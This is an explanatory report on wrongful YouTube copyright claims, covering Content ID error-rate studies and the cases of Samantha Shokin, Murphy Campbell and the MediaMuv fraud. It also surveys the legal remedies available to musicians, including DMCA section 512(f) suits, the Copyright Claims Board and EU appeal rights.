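A more direct way to look for errors is to upload music whose copyright status is known. Ulrich Kaiser, a German music professor, did this on a small scale in 2018. According to TorrentFreak's *YouTube's Content-ID Flags Music Prof's Public Domain Beethoven and Wagner Uploads*, he received claims on copyright-free recordings of music by Bartók, Schubert, Puccini and Wagner.

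*Out of Tune?*, by Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert, is the public summary of a much larger test. It reports that Content ID claimed 45% of the videos it should have left alone and missed 45% of those it should have claimed. A preliminary draft from July 2026, with Catherine Tucker as a fourth author, explains how they reached these figures, though the details may still change.

The researchers uploaded private videos with a blank screen. They recorded which videos received claims, who made the claims and what rights they asserted. They also checked that Content ID had finished scanning each video, so an unclaimed video was one the system had scanned and let through.

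The researchers tested Content ID on music that rights holders could legitimately claim, using 30-second excerpts from 4,000 copyrighted tracks on Spotify. The tracks came from many genres and ranged from obscure to very popular. Content ID claimed 2,186 of the excerpts (54.7%) and missed 1,814.

Content ID claimed about 90% of the tracks from the three major labels, Universal, Sony and Warner, but only about half of those from smaller labels. The gap was widest for obscure music. Among tracks from smaller labels, the most popular were 67 percentage points more likely to be claimed than the least popular. For the majors, the difference was about 25 points.

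Arnórsson and colleagues think that many recordings from smaller labels are missing from the Content ID database. A small label may lack access, pay an intermediary that covers only part of its catalogue, or decide that the likely income isn't worth the cost. The owner of an unclaimed track may therefore not consider it a mistake. But a musician who posts an obscure recording herself, as Shokin did, probably gets little protection from Content ID when other people use it.

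### Old music in free recordings

To look for false claims, the researchers uploaded 790 recordings of classical pieces written between 1521 and 1921. Nobody owned the compositions, and the performers or publishers had released the recordings under Creative Commons licences, which let anyone reuse a work on stated conditions. Most of the recordings were still in copyright, but the licences were non-exclusive, so any claim was an error under YouTube's rules.

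Of the recordings, 378 came from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum in Boston, mostly chamber music and solo piano pieces. The rest were Bach recordings by the pianist Kimiko Ishizaka and computer-played piano pieces that Bernd Krueger prepared in notation software.

Content ID claimed 359 of the 790 videos, or 45.4%. The researchers also adjusted this figure for recordings that the software might be technically unable to recognise. They multiplied the share of videos with a claim by the share of claims that named the right composition, then divided by the share of recordings the software should be able to recognise. Google engineers' earlier tests suggested between 90% and 99.7% for that last number:

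- 0.4544 × 0.926 ÷ 0.997 = 42.2%
- 0.4544 × 0.926 ÷ 0.90 = 46.8%

The adjustment makes little difference. The test suggests an error rate of somewhat under half for classical music that should be free of claims.

Some videos received several claims, bringing the total to 417. The organisation LatinAutorPerf was named in 81 of them (19.4%), more than any other claimant. According to Arnórsson and colleagues, it systematically asserts rights over compositions that it neither owns nor represents. Its claims and those of affiliated organisations relied on incorrect composer information. One claim attributed a piece by Joseph Haydn to Béla Bartók, who was born more than 70 years after Haydn died. The researchers consider the pattern consistent with "copyfraud", false claims of copyright over works that nobody controls.

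The public summary's statement that "copyright trolls" drove the false claims seems too strong. LatinAutorPerf was named in 81 of the 417 claims, about a fifth. Universal's publishing company appeared in 40 and Kontor New Media in 39. Universal's record label appeared in 21, Sony in six and Warner in two. The researchers attribute the record labels' claims mainly to Content ID incorrectly matching one performance to another, which can happen without dishonesty.

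### Recognising music and knowing who owns it

Content ID identified the right track in 97.9% of its claims on the Spotify excerpts and the right composition in 92.6% of its claims on the classical videos. But it linked the classical videos to the wrong recordings. For example, it might identify a 1960s performance of a Bach suite as another artist's 2010 recording.

Suppose a record label owns that 2010 recording. The label has no rights in the older performance or in Bach's music, so its claim is wrong even though the software has correctly recognised the piece. Software that could tell the two performances apart would solve this, but it would not help if someone had registered Haydn's music as Bartók's and claimed to own it.

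The researchers could see the labels on the claims but not the reference files behind them, so they couldn't always tell whether the software had made a mistake or a rights holder had mislabelled a file.

Some claims also applied in the wrong countries. The researchers uploaded recordings of 630 compositions still protected in the EU, some of them in the public domain in the United States. Of 641 claims on the US public-domain works, 315 (49%) still applied in the United States. Rights holders seem to choose countries for a whole composer or catalogue instead of checking each piece. The researchers used the AI model GPT-5 with web search to determine each work's US copyright status. Two other methods gave broadly similar results.

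### How the figures fit together

The 45% error rate is the share of one kind of unclaimable video that received a claim. It is not the share of Content ID claims that are wrong, which also depends on how common such videos are.

If 950 of 1,000 uploads containing music used protected recordings and the other 50 used music that nobody should claim, Content ID would claim 519 of the 950 and 23 of the 50 at the rates in the test. Only 23 of the 542 claims, or about 4%, would be wrong, even though Content ID would have claimed nearly half of the videos that nobody should claim. That 4% would also fit YouTube's dispute figures if uploaders got about one in twelve wrong claims overturned.

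The split between protected and unclaimable music is made up, and the real one is unknown. The error rate for classical music may also be unusually high. Hundreds of pianists have recorded the same Beethoven sonatas, so a new performance has far more similar recordings to match than a newly written song does. Folk songs are probably in between, depending on how many versions are in the database.

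### What this means for a removal request

The test doesn't show how often removal requests are wrong. The videos were private, so no claimant could have found one and reported it through the public form. The consequences were also milder than in Shokin's case. Rights holders chose to run advertising in 96.4% of the claims on the classical videos and blocked the video in 2.6%.

Like the classical recordings, Shokin's is a new performance of an old piece that other people have also recorded. But Content ID's error rate for such recordings can't be applied to Media Nov, which may have used different software or none.

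YouTube's own figures are more relevant, despite the gaps described above. For the second half of 2023, they differ widely between the tools that claimants can use to remove videos.

| Tool | Requests that led to removal | Judged abusive | Judged invalid | Removals that led to a counter-notification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public form | 86.30% | 6.17% | 6.48% | 7.5% |
| Copyright Match Tool | 94.93% | 0.96% | 4.04% | 1.8% |
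| Form for Content ID partners and other approved companies | 98.60% | 0.00% | 1.34% | 1.5% |

The public form attracts the most abuse, probably because anyone can use it. However, reviewers may also be more willing to trust a company that YouTube has already approved. A rate of 0.00% means that they classed virtually none of those requests as abusive, but they may not have checked who owned each work.

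In 2025, uploaders contested 9.9% of removals made through the public form, compared with 0.51% of Content ID claims. Mistakes may be more common among the removals, but uploaders also have more reason to contest them, because they have lost the video and received a strike. *Copyright at the margins* (Reynolds, Kaye and colleagues, 2026) studied 149 copyright controversies recorded on a fan-run wiki about YouTube and found that the wiki's contributors rarely discussed Content ID. This suggests that Content ID, which accounts for 99% of copyright actions, causes a much smaller share of public controversies, though the ones fans choose to write about are not a random sample.

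If YouTube handled counter-notifications in 2025 as it did in late 2023, it forwarded about 57,000 of the 267,000 to claimants and rejected about 202,000. The published totals don't show how many of those it rejected came from people who, like Shokin, may have had the right to use the material.

Shokin's case probably appears in these statistics as a successful removal request followed by a rejected counter-notification, and neither category would mark it as a possible mistake. Media Nov later withdrew its claim, which restored the video, but YouTube's published breakdown for late 2023 doesn't count requests that claimants withdrew after a removal.

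Measuring the error rate for removal requests would require taking a random sample and checking who owned the work in each one. About 400 requests would be enough to estimate the rate to within five percentage points. Checking ownership would be much harder than sampling, since a single folk song can require searching through old scores, contracts and the copyright laws of several countries.

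## Similar claims against other musicians

In March 2026, seven months before Shokin lost her video, someone made copyright claims against another folk singer, Murphy Campbell, over her YouTube recordings of public-domain songs. Campbell had found AI imitations of her music on Spotify that January. No public evidence connects the imitations to the copyright claims, though many accounts of the case treat them as a single scheme.

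### Murphy Campbell

Campbell comes from North Carolina and sings traditional Appalachian ballads. Public Radio East's *They live in these songs* (2026) describes her as working to preserve the sound of the mountains. She found songs on her Spotify profile that she had recorded but never uploaded there, and the vocals sounded wrong. She concluded that someone had taken her performances from YouTube, made AI covers of them and released the covers under her name.

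In *A folk musician became a target for AI fakes*, O'Brien (2026) ran one of the songs, "Four Marys", through two AI detectors, and both rated it as probably AI-generated. Campbell got most of the fakes taken down by becoming what she called "a pest". At least one stayed on Spotify under a second profile with the same name.

The copyright claims started on 25 March, the day Rolling Stone published an article about the imitations. Someone using the name "Murphy Rider" uploaded a series of videos to YouTube through Vydia, a music distributor with access to Content ID. The videos were never public, but Content ID used them to claim several of Campbell's own videos, including "Darling Corey". YouTube told her that she was now sharing the income with the music's owners.

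The songs are all in the public domain. One of them, "In the Pines", dates to at least the 1870s. But Campbell owns her recordings of them, just as Shokin owns hers, so if the claimed recordings were Campbell's, only she could have had a right to claim them.

Her videos stayed online, but she lost income from them. "I am no longer making money on YouTube," she told her followers in a video quoted by Rude Vulture (2026). The amount she lost is not public. She could have disputed the claims, but under Content ID's rules the dispute would have gone to the claimant first, and she did not expect Vydia to listen.

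Campbell's video about the claims spread widely, and by 4 April Vydia had released the claims and banned the user. YouTube declined to comment to O'Brien, but Campbell said it had contacted her and been supportive.

Roy LaManna, who founded Vydia, said that only 0.02% of the more than 6 million Content ID claims the company had filed were found to be invalid. That is about 1,200 claims. Vydia's rate is lower than the rate across YouTube, where uploaders overturned about 0.35% of Content ID claims in 2025, but both figures leave out wrong claims that nobody noticed or contested.

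### LaManna's argument that AI played no part

LaManna answered the accusations on LinkedIn on 3 April. According to Music Business Worldwide, he argued that nobody can copyright AI output and that Content ID makes a claim only when a reference file exactly matches a video. An AI imitation is a new recording, so it would not match the original. "An AI interpolation won't create a claim," he wrote. He argued that Campbell's account would make sense only if somebody had used AI to make a perfect copy of one of her songs.

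He suggested a simpler explanation. Distributors check new uploads against databases of audio fingerprints, and Campbell's recordings were not in them. Someone probably noticed this and registered her songs first.

Even if an AI-generated track has no copyright, Content ID can still compare it with other people's videos, because the system relies on claimants to declare what they own. Submitting such a track would break YouTube's rules, but so would submitting Campbell's recordings without her permission.

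"Exact match" also overstates what Content ID requires. A fingerprint match needs the same recording, but it can succeed despite noise, added instruments and missing parts. YouTube lets rights holders set the length or percentage of a video that must match before Content ID claims it. Content ID also appears to compare melodies, and in the classical music test described earlier it linked performances to other musicians' recordings of the same piece. An AI cover of "Darling Corey" or another banjo player's recording might therefore have matched Campbell's video by its tune.

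Some voice-cloning tools replace the singer but keep the instruments, so a track made that way from Campbell's video would still contain her original banjo recording. But Campbell said the AI had imitated her playing as well as her voice. If so, the banjo on the fakes was probably also AI-generated, which makes an ordinary fingerprint match less likely.

Techdirt's *YouTuber Copyright Struck After Others Layer AI Voiceovers On Video Game Music* (2026) reports an April 2026 case in which a creator called Nubzombie received a copyright strike for a video of himself playing *Silent Hill 2*. The claimant's track was a clear copy of "Promise", from Akira Yamaoka's music for the game, with an AI-generated voice on top. A few hours later, after Nubzombie had posted a complaint about the strike, the same video received a second strike in the name of a different artist.

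This case shows that a track with an AI-generated voice can be the basis for a copyright complaint, even though the part that matches was copied from a human composer. It does not directly contradict LaManna, who was talking about Content ID claims, which do not produce strikes. The target was also someone who had used the game's music, not the composer.

The files that Murphy Rider uploaded would show whether the "Darling Corey" file was Campbell's recording, an altered copy or a different performance. A few minutes of listening might be enough to tell. O'Brien writes that it is unclear whether anyone else has seen the files. LaManna does not describe their contents in his published remarks, and reasons instead from how Content ID works and from what people "likely" did.

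LaManna's explanation is still the most likely. A copy of Campbell's own audio would match easily, and making one requires no AI. But LaManna's argument does not rule out an AI-altered file.

It is less clear that registering her recordings would have protected her. According to YouTube's *Fix reference overlaps*, when two reference files contain the same audio, the partner with the newer file must either exclude that segment or assert exclusive ownership of it. If Campbell's songs had been in Content ID, the newer files should have caused such a conflict. That would help against an honest mistake, but someone willing to steal a singer's income might also falsely assert ownership. Campbell would also have needed a company with access to Content ID to register her recordings.

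### How two events became one story

The Content ID claims against Campbell's videos diverted income from them but did not take them down. In the popular version, an AI company cloned her music and used the clones to claim the videos it had copied. Rude Vulture gives this account and names Vydia as the distributor of the fakes. The summary in OECD's *AI-Generated Music Impersonations and Copyright Fraud Target Folk Artist Murphy Campbell* (2026), which is labelled as AI-generated, states that the AI songs led to copyright fraud and, incorrectly, to "takedowns of her original work".

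Campbell understandably connected the two events, since both happened within three months and involved the same songs. She named an entity called Timeless Sounds IR as the source of the AI songs and said that Vydia was now making money from her videos. LaManna says that Vydia had no connection with Timeless Sounds IR or the fakes. One person could have been behind both events, or Murphy Rider could have read the Rolling Stone article and seen an opportunity. O'Brien calls the timing suspicious, but nobody has publicly identified either party.

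Musicians can also be impersonated without a copyright claim. In *I Hijacked a Real Artist's Spotify with AI Music*, Maiberg (2026) describes generating a song from a simple prompt and getting it onto the official streaming pages of the punk band Lathe of Heaven without the band's knowledge. This kind of impostor earns royalties when people play the fake song, while someone who files a false Content ID claim earns money when people watch the real musician.

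The reggae band Stick Figure lost royalties to an AI-altered copy of its 2019 song "Angels Above Me". According to Brown (2026), in *We were just being ripped off*, the sped-up copy, "Run Run River", drew tens of millions of plays and earned somebody else thousands of dollars, while the band got no credit. Brown also describes the band's efforts to have the copy removed, but does not discuss claims against Stick Figure's own recordings.

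The confusion led some people to suggest boycotting Campbell's YouTube channel because they thought it was posting the AI music. LaManna said that Vydia had also received death threats and evacuated its offices.

### The MediaMuv fraud

The largest known fraud of this type began in 2017, well before AI music generators were widely available. Jose Teran and Webster Batista Fernandez, who worked in the Latin music business in Phoenix, Arizona, set up a company called MediaMuv to collect YouTube royalties on other people's songs. *MediaMuv L.L.C. Principal Guilty of Stealing Millions in Music Royalties* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Arizona, 2023) puts the total at about $23.4 million from more than 50,000 titles. That averages less than $470 per title, which many musicians would not notice losing.

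Most of the victims were Spanish-language artists who were not yet collecting this income. "We didn't even know there was money there," said the manager of one act that lost around $65,000, according to Radio X's *How did two unknown Latin music operators make 23 million from YouTube* (2022), a repost of an investigation by the music magazine Billboard.

MediaMuv worked through AdRev, a rights management company with access to Content ID, and supported its claims with forged contracts. TorrentFreak's *‘Lead’ YouTube Content ID Scammer Sentenced to 46 Months in Prison* reports that MediaMuv was not a direct member of the programme, but Batista said in his plea agreement that it also had direct access. Billboard noted that nobody had accused AdRev or YouTube of wrongdoing.

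YouTube received a warning about MediaMuv in the first month, on 24 May 2017. It came from a rights manager whom Billboard calls Gabriel, who had found MediaMuv claiming a client's song. When he looked into the company, he found a "sketchy" website, a disconnected telephone line and a two-day-old Facebook page. YouTube promised to help look into it, but he never learned whether it did.

Gabriel later found hundreds of wrong claims. AdRev corrected the ones he reported and blamed them on clerical errors and bad data. That explanation was plausible, since different songs often share a title and music databases are full of mistakes. But rights managers typically keep 10–25% of the royalties they collect, so they have a financial reason to believe a client with a large catalogue.

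US tax investigators were examining MediaMuv by August 2019, and a grand jury indicted the two men in November 2021. Both pleaded guilty. In 2023 a judge sentenced Teran to 70 months in prison and Batista to 46. According to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Copyright ID Scammers Must Pay Artists $3.3m Restitution*, the court also ordered them to pay $3,365,352.85 to the roughly 800 artists who had come forward. That is about 14% of what the two men had taken.

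Shokin could not find a working telephone line for Media Nov either, and she too distrusted the company's website. Those details justify asking questions, but many small, badly run businesses fit the same description. The case against MediaMuv rested on forged contracts, bank records and confessions, and there is no comparable evidence against Media Nov.

### Claims on classical recordings

Wrong claims on old music, like those the music professor Ulrich Kaiser received in his 2018 test, can occur without fraud. A record company may reissue an old performance and include it in the catalogue it sends to YouTube. The software identifies the performance correctly but does not account for the fact that its European copyright has expired.

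Nearly all the claims in the larger classical test put advertising on the video instead of blocking it, and the revenue is usually small. At $2 per thousand views, a string quartet video with 5,000 views would earn $10. Neither side has much reason to spend an hour on $10, so a wrong claim can easily stay in place. An uploader who does object has a strong case under YouTube's rules.

### How these cases compare with Shokin's

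| Case | Effect | Deliberate or careless | AI's role in the claim | What ended the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samantha Shokin | Video removed | Unknown | Not shown, though the company advertises AI recognition | The company withdrew it after a journalist's enquiry |
| Murphy Campbell | Income diverted | Apparently deliberate | Not shown; AI imitations appeared separately | The distributor released it after her video spread |
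| MediaMuv's victims | Income diverted | Deliberate, as both men admitted | None reported | A criminal investigation stopped the scheme |
| Classical recordings | Income diverted in most cases | Often careless, possibly deliberate in some | No AI-generated music reported | The uploader has to dispute it |

Shokin's case is the only one of these in which the main harm was a removal. Murphy Rider and MediaMuv left the videos up and claimed the advertising revenue. This difference slightly favours Media Nov, because a removal fits a careless search on behalf of a client better than a plan to steal royalties.

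Media Nov also made its claim under its own name. Murphy Rider used what looks like a pseudonym and reference videos the public could not see, which is hard to explain as an accident.

A removal is also easier to notice than a change in who receives the income. MediaMuv's victims could still watch their videos, and many had no access to the system that showed who was collecting the money. This may partly explain why the fraud lasted about four years.

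### Why publicity can work when an appeal fails

Shokin's two counter-notifications failed, and her video came back after Gault contacted Media Nov. The claims against Campbell disappeared after her complaint went viral. The press accounts don't mention a failed dispute in her case, and she may not have filed one.

*Copyright callouts and the promise of creator-driven platform governance* (Hallinan, Reynolds and Rothenstein, 2024) studied 135 videos from 2019 to 2023 in which creators complained about copyright enforcement on YouTube. The creators criticised abuse of the manual reporting tools nearly twice as often as automated claims, even though Content ID made 98% of all claims. They also complained that it was hard to communicate with the platform.

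A dissatisfied creator can leave YouTube or complain. Leaving is unattractive because it means losing their audience. Creators are unusually well placed to complain because they already have an audience and know how to make a video. But a public complaint has no formal force, so it works only if it persuades someone who can act. Earlier research that Hallinan and colleagues cite found that platforms respond selectively and favour high-profile creators.

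Part of the explanation may be that 404 Media asked a different question from YouTube. YouTube asked whether Shokin's filing gave a valid reason, while 404 Media asked Media Nov which work in its catalogue justified the complaint, and the company did not name one. A claimant can also end the matter at once by withdrawing the claim, without admitting a mistake or waiting for YouTube to change its decision.

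Publicity also makes the claim less worthwhile to the claimant. A 50-second folk song brings in very little, and an article calling the claimant an "AI content mill" could drive away clients. Vydia had an even stronger reason to act quickly, because its access to Content ID depends on YouTube's trust.

Public complaints did not stop MediaMuv, however. Videos accusing the company were on YouTube by 2018, and an anonymous Twitter account with a small audience published details about the two men for four years, often tagging local news outlets and the tax authorities. Nobody has established what prompted the tax investigation or whether the account contributed. MediaMuv was earning millions of dollars, so it had far more reason to ignore criticism than Media Nov had over one video.

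These few cases probably make publicity look more effective than it is, and formal appeals look less effective than they are. Suppose 1,000 uploaders with good cases file counter-notifications, and 600 get their videos back. Of the other 400, 20 complain publicly, five of those get press coverage, and four of the five recover their videos. Someone who follows the news would see five failed appeals and four successes for publicity. But appeals would have worked for 60% of the uploaders, and publicity for 1% of those whose appeals had failed. These numbers are invented, but real news coverage is selective in the same way, because the press rarely reports successful appeals.

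The sample that Hallinan and colleagues used has a similar limit. They found most of the videos by searching YouTube and added 20 that had appeared in recommendations or news coverage. Half of the 135 videos had more than 50,000 views, and 27 had more than 500,000. Creators who complained to a few dozen followers would be harder to find, and those who gave up without making a video could not appear in the sample.

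Publicizing a dispute can lead to further copyright complaints. Campbell said that several platforms removed her video about the dispute after one such complaint. When a claimant withdraws a claim because of publicity, only that case is resolved. YouTube restored Shokin's recording but has not announced any change to how it screens counter-notifications.

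## What a musician can do about a false claim

Publicity got Shokin's video back, but it did not compensate her or establish that she owned the recording. US law lets an uploader sue over a false removal request if the uploader can show the claimant knew it was false. Even if Shokin won, she might struggle to collect money from a company in Ireland. The cheaper US tribunal for copyright disputes cannot hear a claim against a foreign company, and Europe's stronger appeal rights probably don't cover someone living in the United States.

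### Suing for misrepresentation

Section 512(f) of the DMCA applies to anyone who "knowingly materially misrepresents" that material infringes copyright. According to *Enttech Media Group LLC v. Okularity, Inc.* (2021), from the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, the uploader must prove that the claimant knowingly made a false and important statement about infringement, that the platform relied on it, and that the uploader suffered harm as a result.

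Shokin could easily show that YouTube relied on Media Nov's request. Harm would also be easy to show, at least in California and the other western states under the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. That court's decision in *Lenz v. Universal Music* (2015, amended 2016) allows an uploader to seek nominal damages, a token sum for someone who cannot prove a financial loss. Proving what Media Nov knew would be hard.

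Suing under state law doesn't avoid this problem. In *A 512(f) Case Survived a Motion to Dismiss. Guess What Happened Next*, the law professor Eric Goldman reports a September 2026 ruling in *Peterson v. Berggren*, a dispute over artwork on Etsy and Shopify. The judge allowed a section 512(f) claim to continue but ruled that it displaced a state-law claim for interference with business. In *Parmar v. Google*, decided the same month, another judge ruled that section 512(f) allows only damages, not an order to stop someone's conduct. But in an earlier case on Goldman's list, a large YouTube channel won a temporary order against further removal requests.

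Shokin could also ask a federal court to declare that her recording does not infringe. She would not need to prove what Media Nov knew, and the company's announcement of legal proceedings would help show that the dispute is ongoing. She would not receive damages, but the declaration would settle the question Media Nov left open when it withdrew its claim. In either kind of lawsuit, she could demand the company's contracts and its records of how it found her video.

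### What the claimant has to know

Under the usual standard, which comes from the 2004 Ninth Circuit case *Rossi v. Motion Picture Association of America*, a claimant who makes an honest mistake is not liable, even if the mistake was unreasonable. Michael Rossi's website advertised full-length films for download. The association complained to his internet provider without trying to download one. The court ruled in the association's favour because the association honestly believed that the site was infringing.

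In *Lenz*, the Ninth Circuit added a requirement that claimants consider *fair use* before sending a notice. Fair use is the US rule that allows some uses of copyrighted material without permission, for example in criticism or teaching. Stephanie Lenz had posted a 29-second video of her small children dancing to Prince's "Let's Go Crazy". An assistant at Universal, who searched YouTube for Prince's songs every day, recognised the music and put her video in a notice listing more than 200 others. His guidelines did not mention fair use. The court held that a jury should decide whether Universal had formed an honest belief about fair use, but the parties settled before a trial in 2018, almost eleven years after Lenz sued.

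YouTube treated Lenz's counter-notification differently from Shokin's. Lenz's first one lacked the required statement under penalty of perjury, but YouTube forwarded it anyway, and Universal objected. Lenz then found free legal help and filed a second one. Her video was back about five weeks after she learned of its removal.

An August 2026 ruling by a federal court in Massachusetts shows that a claimant may have to do little before sending a takedown notice. Channel 781, a group of volunteer journalists, had posted clips of local government meetings recorded by a public-access television station. The station sent YouTube three notices about fifteen videos, and YouTube temporarily disabled the group's account days before a local election. According to Goldman, a station employee had prepared by reading an email and watching a YouTube video about fair use, and then chose only clips without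 editing or commentary. The judge ruled that this was enough, even if the analysis was poor, and that a wish to silence the journalists would not have mattered.

Goldman considers this a typical end to a section 512(f) case. Gedlu (2026) writes in *Court Rules Against Citizen Journalists in DMCA Takedown Case* that the court set the bar "far too low". Gedlu was writing for EFF, which represents Channel 781 and plans to appeal. The uploader also lost in *Shaffer v. Kavarnos*, a fair use dispute tried without a jury in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York in July 2025.

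The Massachusetts ruling would help Media Nov. Novaknown takes the company's remark about views and revenue as proof of "what the claims are for", but someone who files claims for money can still sincerely believe the claims are valid. If an employee heard Shokin's voice in a client's dance track and trusted the client, the company made an honest mistake. The case against Media Nov would be much stronger if the company had relied on Koutev's arrangement while knowing that it had no agreement with his successors.

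Shokin's emails can't prove that Media Nov knew its claim was false when it made it, because she sent them after the removal. They would matter if the company filed a second request. In a case described in Loeb & Loeb's *Mishiyev v. UMG Recordings Inc* (2024), an uploader argued that his counter-notifications had already told the record companies that his videos were fair use, but the court doubted that the videos were. Shokin would have a better argument, since she could tell Media Nov who sang on the recording and offer it the files.

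### Notices that nobody read

In both *Rossi* and the Channel 781 case, people had formed an opinion about the material. If Media Nov's software found Shokin's video and filed the request automatically, perhaps nobody at the company had formed any belief about the video.

The first version of *Lenz* suggested that computer algorithms could be "a valid and good faith middle ground" for claimants with large numbers of videos to check. According to Fish & Richardson's *Ninth Circuit Issues Amended Opinion in Dancing Baby DMCA Notice and Takedown*, the court deleted that passage in 2016. It also deleted a statement that a claimant's consideration of fair use "need not be searching or intensive". Internet and Technology Law's *The Dancing Baby Returns* notes that the deleted paragraphs had implied automated programs were sufficient. The deletion did not make automation unlawful, so later courts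 had to decide whether it was enough.

One of those courts heard a claim against Okularity, a company that searches social media for celebrity photographs on behalf of photo agencies. *512(f) Claim Against Robo-Notice Sender Can Proceed* (Goldman, 2020) describes how Okularity sent Instagram 48 notices against the magazine *Paper*. Instagram disabled the magazine's account, and Okularity offered to settle for $1 million. The magazine's owner, ENTTech, alleged that software had generated the notices, which all contained the same several paragraphs about fair use. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California did not decide whether the allegations were true, but it let the claim proceed because the pasted text did not settle whether anyone had considered the photographs.

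An earlier case is closer to Shokin's problem because it concerned ownership. Warner Bros. had used software to find and delete files on the hosting site Hotfile, including some that Warner did not own. In 2013 a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss Hotfile's section 512(f) claim before trial, and the parties then settled. An automated notice can therefore lead to a serious lawsuit, but neither case produced a final ruling that sending a notice no person has read is enough for liability.

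In his partial dissent in *Lenz*, Judge Milan Smith argued that a claimant makes a knowing misrepresentation if it knows that it has no idea whether its statement is true. The majority accepted that a claimant may be liable for deliberately avoiding the truth, but only if it believed there was a high probability that the video was lawful. That belief is difficult to prove when a notice is automated, because nobody looked at the video and so could have suspected that it was lawful.

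Courts may be stricter with uploaders than with copyright owners. Goldman's *Does 512(f) Apply Differently to Counternotices Compared to Takedown Notices?* discusses a case in which a judge allowed a claim against someone accused of defending videos he had deliberately not watched. Goldman points out that copyright owners send enormous numbers of automated notices without reading them, and that *Rossi* excuses this. In *Global Brothers v. Golby* (2025), the court ruled against a bookseller who had sworn that Shopify removed his listing by mistake, because he had relied only on what his suppliers told him. Shokin faces little risk of this kind, since she knows who made her recording.

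Gault quotes Media Nov's advertising for a rights management system that combines "cutting-edge technology and legal expertise". That could support an allegation that the company automates its requests, but Shokin would still need evidence that it did so in her case and that nobody checked the result.

### How much money uploaders have recovered

The largest award was against Nicholas Minor, a YouTuber who pretended to work for the game company Bungie and sent YouTube 96 false notices against videos about its game *Destiny 2*. According to TorrentFreak's *YouTuber Liable For Bogus DMCA Notice "Awareness Campaign" Targeting Bungie*, he admitted that he had no authority to send them and that he had "gravely messed up". A federal judge found him liable in March 2024. Goldman's post *Plaintiffs Make Some Progress in 512(f) Cases* calls the case an easy win, given Minor's admissions and lack of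 opposition.

The two sides then agreed on a judgment of $8.1 million, as TorrentFreak's *$8.1m Damages Agreed By YouTuber & Bungie For 96 Bogus DMCA Notices* reports. That is $150,000 for each of 54 works, the maximum for wilful copyright infringement. Section 512(f) only compensates for actual harm, so the figure is weak evidence of what a judge would award in a contested case. Minor also conceded in *Bungie Inc v. Does 1-10* that he had hurt several fans financially and emotionally, but the money was for Bungie because the fans were not suing him.

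YouTube sued Christopher Brady in August 2019. He had used false identities to file removal requests, then demanded payment from the uploaders to cancel their strikes. UBC Video Game Law names the *Minecraft* creators Kenzo and ObbyRaidz among his targets. Brady settled by paying $25,000 and apologizing. Extortion messages are much better evidence than an unexplained claim from a distributor that the claimant knew the claim was false.

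A 2015 case is a more realistic guide to what one uploader might recover. A British group had used a false notice to get a student journalist's interview removed from WordPress.com, and its press officer did not appear in court to defend himself. The court awarded $25,084, made up of $22,264 for lawyers' fees, $1,860 for the time of the platform's staff and $960 for the journalist's own time.

If Shokin's video was offline for six weeks, it lost roughly 3,600 views, based on its average of about 600 a week over four years. At $2 per thousand views, that is about $7 in advertising income. The time she spent on emails and counter-notifications would be worth far more. She could also ask for legal fees, but she would get them only if she won, and filing a federal lawsuit costs about $400 before she pays a lawyer.

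### Suing a company in Ireland

A US court might well accept a case against Media Nov. In *Dudnikov v. Chalk & Vermilion* (2008), a British company had used eBay's complaint procedure to stop a Colorado couple's auction. A federal appeals court ruled that the couple could sue the company in Colorado because it had deliberately acted against their business there. Media Nov likewise asked an American platform to remove an American musician's video, though Media Nov may not have known where she lived.

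Collecting the money would be harder. If Media Nov ignored the lawsuit, a US court could rule against it by default. But Irish courts normally enforce such a judgment only if the defendant was present in the foreign country or agreed to the court's authority, a rule Ireland's Supreme Court kept in its 2012 *Flightlease* decision. The DMCA requires an uploader who files a counter-notification to accept the jurisdiction of a US court, but it does not require this of the claimant.

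Shokin could try to collect from any money that US companies owe Media Nov. She could also sue in Ireland for malicious falsehood, but she would have to prove malice, which is no easier than proving knowledge.

### The Copyright Claims Board

The Copyright Claims Board, the US tribunal for smaller copyright disputes, can hear misrepresentation claims under section 512(f). It charges $100 to bring a case and doesn't require a lawyer. But 17 U.S.C. 1504(d)(4) excludes claims against anyone residing outside the United States, and the Los Angeles telephone number on Media Nov's website does not make it a US resident. The only exception is for a foreign party that started the proceeding, so if Media Nov took its "underlying copyright dispute" to the board, Shokin could file a misrepresentation counterclaim.

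Even a US company could avoid the board by opting out within 60 days. The uploader would then have to go to federal court or drop the matter. If the company did nothing, the board's decision would bind it. EFF expects most well-informed parties to opt out, and Goldman, in *A Summary of the Copyright Claims Board (CCB)*, advises defendants to do so quickly. He warns that the limited exchange of evidence could leave facts that would clear them undiscovered, and that the right of appeal is too narrow to correct bad decisions.

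EFF is mainly concerned about people accused of infringement. In *A New Tactic for Copyright Trolls Emerges* (EFF, 1 December 2026), Trendacosta calls the board a "pseudo-court" and describes a new attack on free expression through copyright. (A "copyright troll" uses infringement claims mainly to extract payments.) She writes that people can in theory escape the board by opting out, but that this depends on instructions they are "supposed to receive" with the claim. Someone who missed or misunderstood those instructions could be bound by a decision.

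The Illusion of More's *Where Are All the Trolls at the CCB?* disagrees, arguing that EFF and others predicted many trolls who never came. Both views could be right, since a tribunal can have few abusive cases overall and still be dangerous for the people in them. If Shokin received papers from the board, she should not ignore them. She could opt out, which would force Media Nov to sue in federal court or give up, or she could stay and bring her counterclaim cheaply.

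### Appeal rights in the European Union

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform that removes a video must tell the uploader why, and whether it used automated means to find the video or decide to remove it. The uploader then has at least six months to complain free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the platform's decision, which cannot be left to software alone. If the uploader still disagrees, she can take the case to a certified dispute body at little or no cost. That body should normally decide within 90 days, but the platform does not have to follow its decision.

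These rights would have addressed several of Shokin's complaints, especially that she could not reach a human. But the act covers services offered to people located or established in the EU, whatever their nationality, so an American living in New York probably can't use it, even if many of her viewers are European.

The act also requires platforms to warn people who frequently send "manifestly unfounded" notices, and then to suspend processing of their notices if they continue. Media Nov is an Irish company, so this rule could affect it regardless of where Shokin lives. But one withdrawn claim would not be enough to trigger a suspension, because the rule applies only to frequent abuse.

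Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive requires rights holders to justify their requests to large video and music platforms, and it requires a person to review disputed removals. The article refers to "users" without a residence requirement, but it takes effect through each country's own copyright law. At best, Shokin might have used it to restore her video for viewers in an EU country, but not in the United States.

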